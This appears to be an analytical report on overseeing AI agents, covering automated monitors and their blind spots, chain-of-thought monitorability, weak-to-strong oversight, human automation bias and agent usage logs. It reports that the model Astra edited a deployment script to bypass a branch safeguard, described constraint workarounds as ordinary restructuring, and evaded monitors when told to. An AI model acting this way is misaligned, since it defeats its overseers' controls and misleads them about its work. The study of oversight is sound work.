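A monitor can judge every action correctly and still miss harm that the actions cause together. For example, an agent allowed to look up customer records to answer queries could copy the database by looking up 50,000 records one after another, even though each lookup is permitted. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. A monitor that receives one request at a time also cannot detect when an agent is refused access and then tries another route, which Arora would treat as a warning sign.

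When a monitor judges each action separately, false alarms also accumulate. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task of 100 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% per action, the chance is 63%.

A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step can judge sequences of actions, but it needs far more computation. For a task with 100 steps of 500 tokens each, it reads about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 50,000 if it reads each step only once, unless it can reuse earlier work. Rereading after every tenth step cuts the total to 275,000 tokens, but an error may go unexamined for nine steps. A sensible compromise would be to check each irreversible action against the full history before it runs, and to check everything else at intervals.

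Current detectors differ in when they give a verdict. *DriftNet* (2026) mentions StepGuard, a small model trained to judge each action, and detectors that score only completed trajectories. A verdict on a completed trajectory can help with repair or retraining, but it comes too late to block any of the actions.

A monitor that intervenes during the task also has to get the timing right. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a language model simulate 1,139 tasks in which an agent put efficiency before safety. They marked the turn with the first sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one task, the first is a warning that some files are critical, and the second is the agent's command to skip confirmation and delete them. Sixteen models read the tasks turn by turn and chose whether to interrupt.

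The best model, GPT-4o, named the right risk and interrupted after the first sign of it but before it was too late in 40.7% of tasks. On average, the models interrupted 46.6% of tasks before the first sign of risk and only 0.4% too late. Every task eventually became dangerous, so the test did not include harmless work. But the early interruptions happened while nothing was visibly wrong, which suggests that many of these monitors would also stop a lot of harmless tasks.

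GPT-4o also wrote the first version of the labels, so its lead may partly reflect agreement with itself, although human checkers agreed with 90.4% of the labels. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Some of the models relied heavily on particular words. When Sun and colleagues replaced alarming vocabulary with neutral terms, the models with openly available weights largely lost their ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models kept theirs. A monitor that depends on words such as "restricted" will interrupt legitimate work on restricted files. It will also miss a wrong tax total, which contains no alarming words.

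Developers may also fail to connect a monitor to everything the agents do. If a monitor that catches 90% of errors covers only 80% of the work, it catches 72% of errors overall, assuming errors are spread evenly across the work. According to The Indian Express, the research organisation METR lists incomplete coverage among the ways a monitor of single actions can fail, along with criteria that leave out the harmful action and human reviewers who wrongly clear it.

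Even with full coverage, the rules may not match the limits people intended. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to make an emergency change and deploy it from a branch (a separate copy of the code) that had not been reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception. OpenAI's monitor classed this as serious misbehaviour. Whether that was correct depends on the user's authority to waive the safeguard, which the conversation may not reveal. Two competent monitors could reasonably disagree until someone writes down who may waive which safeguards.

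### How much written reasoning reveals

A chain of thought helps a monitor only if it contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can understand. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model score chains of thought for coverage and legibility. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output, and legibility is whether a person can follow it. Several leading models of the time scored highly. However, a chain of thought can be complete and readable even when the model chose its answer for another reason, such as a hint in the prompt.

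OpenAI's evaluation suite of December 2025 includes tests of automated monitors. An agent performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the agent did. In intervention tests, researchers change something, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect the change's effect on the agent's answer. In process tests, the monitor must identify the steps the agent took on a problem with few possible solutions. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent's code games its reward.

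The suite tests monitorability, which does not require the agent to write down everything. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model doing long multiplication, which can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 because the monitor can fill in that step itself.

In its basic form, the suite's score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing therefore scores zero. But the score is unsuitable for estimating reviewers' workload. In the example with 100,000 actions, the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.891 and the one with a 0.1% rate scores 0.899, although the first raises about nine times as many alarms.

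Chance can also distort the results. In each intervention test, researchers run the agent 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and keep only the problems where the change seems to have had an effect. If the change had no effect, nearly half the problems will seem to show one by chance. A monitor that correctly finds no influence on these problems counts as having missed it. In one training run, this made monitorability appear to fall when the model had mostly stopped responding to the change. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether there is an effect and the other 12 to score the monitor. With that correction, too few valid cases remained late in training to report a result.

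OpenAI reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from its chain of thought at most reasoning lengths, and usually from its full record. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed with longer reasoning, but it remained in the tests of destructive actions and in one set of health questions. In these tests, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them in a way that appeared independent of the change. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint.

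Action-only monitoring worked better for Astra than for Sol. The improvement is partly real, because in two of the tests Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. But on one test, the difference came mostly from two cases in which the monitor misread Sol.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the decline and describes the model's own good behaviour as the main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. The system card adds that if the trend continued in later models, OpenAI would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Monitors also missed some of what Astra did when OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection.

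The decline makes a more encouraging result harder to interpret. In the 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If Astra is harder to monitor, missed cases could account for some of its lower count. For missed cases to explain the whole difference, the monitor's catch rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely, because acts such as deleting data or using someone's credentials appear in the record of actions. An audit that looked for cases without relying on the monitor's flags would give a firmer answer.

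### Monitors that share the agent's blind spots

If the monitor and the agent are similar models, the monitor may miss an error for the same reason the agent made it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They built on an existing measure,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

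where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5.

In this example, both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions. When the agent makes a mistake, a monitor that relies on its own answer is also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This makes it more relevant to monitoring, because a monitor with a different wrong answer would still object to the agent's answer.

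In one study, nine models without an answer key judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

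Goel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which model judges favoured their own outputs, longer texts, or options in certain positions. Stopping a model from judging its own work removes only the most obvious of these biases. Using a judge from another company may help less as models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

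This evidence is correlational and comes from exam-style questions, so the size of the effect for monitors of agents is uncertain. Using a different model is probably not enough on its own. Like an agent checking its own work, a monitor also needs evidence that is independent of the error.

### Weaker monitors and stronger agents

OpenAI tested Astra with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. Language models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. The overseer had to identify the culprit in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a fault planted in a program, or contain an AI at a fictional company. The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about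 9% of the time.

Greater general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in every game except the programming one. There it helped the opponent more, but only because stronger models more often succeeded in planting a working fault; those faults were no harder to spot.

When the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated rate of successful oversight was 51.7% for the debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the program and 9.4% for the fictional company. The debate result is hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

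These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Chains help only when the task favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. The overseer then beats an opponent 400 points stronger 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. If the task favours neither side, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time and two 200-point steps both succeed 6% of the time.

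Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on one another, which could make the result better or worse. The opponents in their tests were also models told to play a role and win. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to get it past the monitor, so monitors should catch ordinary errors more often. But a monitor less capable than the agent may still not understand the work well enough to find them.

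### Errors that no monitor catches

The best argument for monitors is that they save work. Reading all 100,000 daily actions at two minutes each would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate reduces that to about four. A monitor can also block an action before it runs, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

The value of these savings depends on what the monitor misses, which is hard to measure. If a monitor catches all 100 failures in a test set, its true miss rate for failures of that kind could still be about 3%. The result cannot be used to estimate the miss rate for other kinds of failure. Test sets contain only failures that somebody has already recognised or invented, so they leave out the kinds that nobody has noticed. They also cannot show how often failures occur in real use.

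Reading a random sample of unflagged actions avoids this bias but rarely finds anything. In the original example, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among nearly 100,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of finding it.

Developers could also estimate how many errors go undetected by comparing two monitors. Suppose one finds 60 real errors in a month, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second monitor caught two-thirds of the first one's errors. If it catches two-thirds of all errors, there were 75 in total, and since the two monitors found 70 between them, about five escaped both. This estimate is reliable only if the monitors miss errors independently. If there were another 30 errors that neither monitor could detect, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be five. To find those errors, developers would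 need evidence that doesn't come from the monitors, such as a customer's complaint or accounts that don't balance.

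## Studies of people supervising automated systems

When an error escapes every automated monitor, only a person can notice it. Psychologists and engineers studied how well people do this job long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator supervises. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when the automation fails. Takeovers are rare and difficult, and automation has removed the everyday practice that would prepare the operator for them.

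An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. It is then hard to tell whether a fault or clumsy control is causing the swings. Operators also forget how the plant behaves if they don't use that knowledge. They need a current picture of the process too, which they have no time to build if they must take over within seconds. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

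An engineer is in a similar position when an agent stops with an error after editing a program for three hours. The engineer has to work out what the agent changed and why before repairing anything. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Most engineers who supervise coding agents today likewise learned by writing code themselves.

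Automation can also hide a fault. If a controller keeps compensating for a slow leak, the readings stay normal until it no longer can, and by then it may be too late for the operator to step in. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent that works around a broken tool without mentioning it hides the fault from its overseer in the same way.

Bainbridge argued mainly from plant experience and gave few numbers. The experiments below supply some.

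### Attention, understanding and trust

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth tested how long people can watch for rare events. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the later ones. Bainbridge drew on this work to say that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim goes further than Mackworth's figures, since his participants still caught most of the double steps after two hours. However, an overseer may wait weeks for an agent's next serious mistake, whereas Mackworth's participants had 24 double steps an hour to keep them alert.

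Making operators do something at regular intervals does not necessarily keep them attentive. Plants used to require operators to keep a log, which demands more of them than clicking "approve" does, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An overseer who is watching the screen may still lack situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts and understanding what they imply. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects this awareness by having people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an early kind of AI program, which then failed. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide on their own after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was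 the shift from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them.

According to a talk hosted by NASA, the more of a job automation does, the more it helps when it works and the greater the problems when it fails. The talk recommends transparency as a remedy. For AI agents, however, transparency can mean thousands more lines of reasoning and tool output, and overseers already have more than they can read.

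Automation bias is a different problem, because it affects people who have the right information in front of them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

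| What the aid did | Events | Right responses without the aid | Right responses with the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The figure of "about 6" comes from subtracting the other rows from the total. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not report, while students without it almost never missed them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none, and 23% followed all six.

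The students followed the aid over gauges they knew to be accurate, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The aid was still useful overall, preventing about 11 errors per person and causing about 6. But it would have done net harm if each error it caused had done more than 1.8 times the damage of each one it prevented. Someone overseeing an agent has to make the same comparison, and the result depends more on which errors get through than on how many.

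Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), gives little reason to expect that professionals would do better than Skitka's participants, who were students in a session of about an hour and a half. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that complacency, a failure to check automation closely enough, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Users of commercial agents usually have a whole job to attend to, which is more than the joystick task Skitka's students had.

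### When a person and an AI decide together

People overseeing an AI catch its mistakes, but they also sometimes overrule it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy scores, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

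The pairs beat people working alone, with a g of 0.64. Against whichever of the two was better alone, they usually did worse:

| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
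| Creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Participants would have scored 73% by always accepting the AI's answer, so overriding it lowered their accuracy by 4 points. When the task was to classify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two was right on about 95% of the birds, so participants were very good at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

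As agents improve, more of their work will resemble the hotel reviews, where the person's corrections do more harm than good on average. But oversight has purposes besides raising average accuracy. An overseer who wrongly blocks five harmless actions in a hundred but stops one that would have erased a customer database is still well worth having, even though the system's accuracy is lower as a result.

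Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference in these experiments, and whether the participants were experts didn't matter much either. Dividing a task between the person and the AI in advance looks more promising, but only three experiments tried it, and their average effect of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

The results varied greatly between experiments, and most of the experiments involved a single choice, such as how to label an image. None of the AI systems was newer than mid-2023. These experiments are only a rough guide to overseeing a current agent, which requires judging a long chain of actions.

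### Does skill fade?

Bainbridge's claim about lost practice is harder to test, because skills fade over months of ordinary work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4%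 of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the result. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long each examination took, so they could not check whether busier doctors were hurrying.

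With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below their rate before AI was introduced. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their detection rate with AI should have been much higher. Either they had become less attentive both with and without AI, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

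The fall was also larger among the five female doctors (15.1 points) than among the 14 male doctors (2.9 points). It was largest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, where some decline was likely by chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After its removal their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their rate before AI.

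This study was not randomised either, and its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a true fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The result makes a general loss of skill less likely but does not rule it out. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study of more than 4,700 matched cases, presents that study as evidence that doctors who used AI continued to learn.

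It is still unclear whether a few months of AI assistance weakens a well-practised skill. The doctors in all these studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves, so they lost far less practice than an engineer who stops writing code and only reviews an agent's output.

### Rules that require human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. It argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. Requiring oversight also does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility onto the overseer. An official who must approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, but is still named as the person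 who approved them.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known rule of the kind he criticises. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring or credit scoring and AI in some regulated products. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. For most uses of AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

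These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak defence if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent the bias. The Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch.

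There is still a good case for such rules. Without them, a company might never build a stop control or give anyone the authority to use it. A human supervisor may also know things that the system's records leave out, and gives people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. Bainbridge expected that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support adding the AI where the realistic alternative is a person working alone.

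Green's claim that people cannot supervise automated systems is too sweeping, since the participants who classified birds did so very well. His demand for evidence is more convincing. To keep human overseers without giving false reassurance, a regulator could require a company to plant known errors, report how many its overseers catch, and change the design if the number is too low.

### The proposed loop of degraded oversight

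Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. They propose a feedback loop in which training agents on tired overseers' approvals weakens oversight further, but the evidence varies a good deal between steps of the loop.

- **People check less when automation usually works.** Skitka and others have measured this in simulators. For AI agents the evidence is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
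- **Approvals become training data.** Companies do evaluate deployed agents partly by how users respond, and they train models on human feedback. How much weight they give to routine approvals is not public.
- **Training on flawed approval makes wrong outputs more convincing.** Wen and colleagues measured this in their training experiments, with small models and paid judges.
- **More convincing outputs make people check less.** This is conjecture. Wen and colleagues' programming judges became less accurate without spending any less time.

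Nobody has followed the whole feedback loop through several generations of a model. Even if every link is real, the loop would not necessarily keep making oversight worse. For example, fatigue might lower the share of errors that overseers catch by 10 percentage points, and training on their approvals might lower it by another 5. If each later round did half as much damage as the one before, the total loss would level off at 20 points. Oversight would keep getting worse only if the damage did not shrink from round to round.

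Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate the results of a search engine, but have to authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a long plan. People may well adapt by checking less, which can be sensible. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 actions and each check takes two minutes, finding an error takes about 33 hours. That is far too long to spend on finding a typo, but it may be worthwhile for an error that would empty a bank account. The danger is that people develop the same checking habit for both kinds of error.

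Developers could also break the loop fairly simply by checking a sample of approved work against an independent measure, such as whether the code later failed, and training only on approvals that pass this check. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on preferences under a similar condition. They also recommend that whoever approves an action should not benefit from its approval, which is hard to arrange when the overseer is the agent's user.

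### Making people judge for themselves

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including enforced breaks and prompts for supervisors to state the assumption behind an approval. Researchers have tested only some of them on people.

One way to reduce overseers' acceptance of a machine's mistakes is to make them commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's. Buçinca and others (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants decided first and could then revise their choice, while others had to wait for the AI's recommendation or ask to see it. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations under these designs than when they immediately saw the recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful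 thinking benefited most.

A company that sells agents has little reason to add a feature its customers dislike. The method also uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites an early study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators worked out the decision anyway and then had to check the computer's version too. The method makes most sense for a few important decisions. For example, an engineer could write down the correct tax for three unusual orders before looking at the agent's repair, which takes a few minutes and also produces a test the agent did not write.

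People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, and planting extra ones can help. Wolfe and others (2005) had people search cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The same group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again. Airport software already similarly inserts pictures of weapons into scans of real bags.

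Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling overseers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one immediately afterwards, should reduce this problem because they can then tell planted errors from the agent's own. The harness must also stop planted errors from taking effect when the overseer approves them.

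Planted errors also measure how well oversight is working, though a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. An overseer who catches seven out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Collecting enough tests to judge one person takes time. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. Overseers may also learn to recognise planted errors and watch only for those.

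### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

An overseer's attention is limited, so each unnecessary approval prompt leaves less for the necessary ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending only some of them.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor ranks them by risk. If a reviewer checks only the 20 riskiest, which include 6 of the harmful ones, they are fresh enough to catch 90% of those and stop 5.4 on average. If they check the 100 riskiest, which include 9, they tire somewhat, catch 70%, and stop 6.3. If they have to approve all 500, they catch only 20% and stop 2.

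The best number of requests therefore depends on how quickly reviewers tire and how well the monitor ranks the actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* estimates the effect from scored data and a model of fatigue, not from observing reviewers, so a company would have to measure the effect on its own reviewers. The monitor's blind spots also matter more under this arrangement, because no person reviews an action that it wrongly ranks as safe.

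Developers can also reduce the number of approval requests without hiding anything from the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. The agent then asks once instead of twenty times, and the reviewer can see how the changes fit together. This works for edits to a copy of the code, but not for payments or deletions, which need approval before they happen. If a program can check something by itself, such as whether the tests ran, a person doesn't need to.

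### Critiques and debate

Some work is too long or difficult for even an alert overseer to judge unaided. One response is to have a second model criticise the first model's work. Saunders and others (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

McAleese and others (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false bugs than it did. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked as flawless, so critiques could help correct the training signal as well as individual answers.

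An overseer can defer to a critic as readily as to the agent. A critique is more useful if it includes something the overseer can check, such as a line of code and an input that makes it fail. A critique that only says the code looks unsafe gives the overseer a second opinion but no evidence.

In debate, two models or people argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. Each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims, while a single adviser has no opponent to do so. Michael and others (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human debaters who had read a story and judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges answered questions about the story correctly 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

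*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and others, 2024) used language models as the debaters in a similar task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. An earlier experiment by Parrish and others (2022) found no benefit when people read just one argument for each of two answers. The debaters' chance to reply to each other may therefore be important, although the studies also differed in other ways.

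These tasks suited debate unusually well because the answer was in the text, a computer could verify that each quotation was genuine, and one of the two sides was right. Many decisions about agents, such as whether a proposed database redesign will cause trouble in a year, lack those features. The judges also spent many minutes on each question. A company could spend that long deciding whether an agent should move a customer's records to a new system, but not reviewing each of the hundreds of small actions that follow.

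## Records of agents in everyday use

Software companies record how people respond to the many small actions agents take. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers built on its models.

When Anthropic collected these data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before acting by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

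Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. An agent is unlikely to ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, such as a misunderstood tax rule.

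### Complacency or a change of method

Anthropic interprets these trends as a change in how people supervise. With experience, in its view, users go from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A less favorable interpretation is that people stop checking an agent that is usually right, much as the students in Skitka's experiment did with their automated aid.

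The rise in interruptions is evidence against pure complacency, since users who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. But it doesn't show that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. Suppose 10% of a new user's turns go wrong and the user interrupts half of those. An experienced user with harder tasks might see 30% of turns go wrong and interrupt three in ten of them. The interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% while the share of errors caught fell from 50% to 30%. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks may explain part of the rise.

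Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. People stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also reports the trends in automatic approval and interruption separately, so it is unclear whether the same users do both.

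Interrupting an agent is a good substitute for approving its actions beforehand only when the user can undo what it has already done. A bad edit to a file under version control is easy to reverse, but a sent email is not. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only those calls needed approval, a person would review about one call in 125, which seems manageable if software can identify them reliably.

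In the same sample, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude estimated both figures and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

### Plans and tests as stand-ins for the work

Usage logs record what people clicked but not what they were thinking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study when discussing developers' shortcuts.

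The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They divided the job into small tasks, agreed a plan with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. Several then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. In the tax example, a plan to correct the calculation and run the tests would read the same whether the agent fixed the formula or wrote special cases for the test orders.

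Several developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with guaranteed tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Others pointed out that everything then depends on the quality of the tests, which the agent itself often writes.

Developers relied most on agents for work they knew least about. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, but results from Goel and colleagues suggest that two models often make the same mistake.

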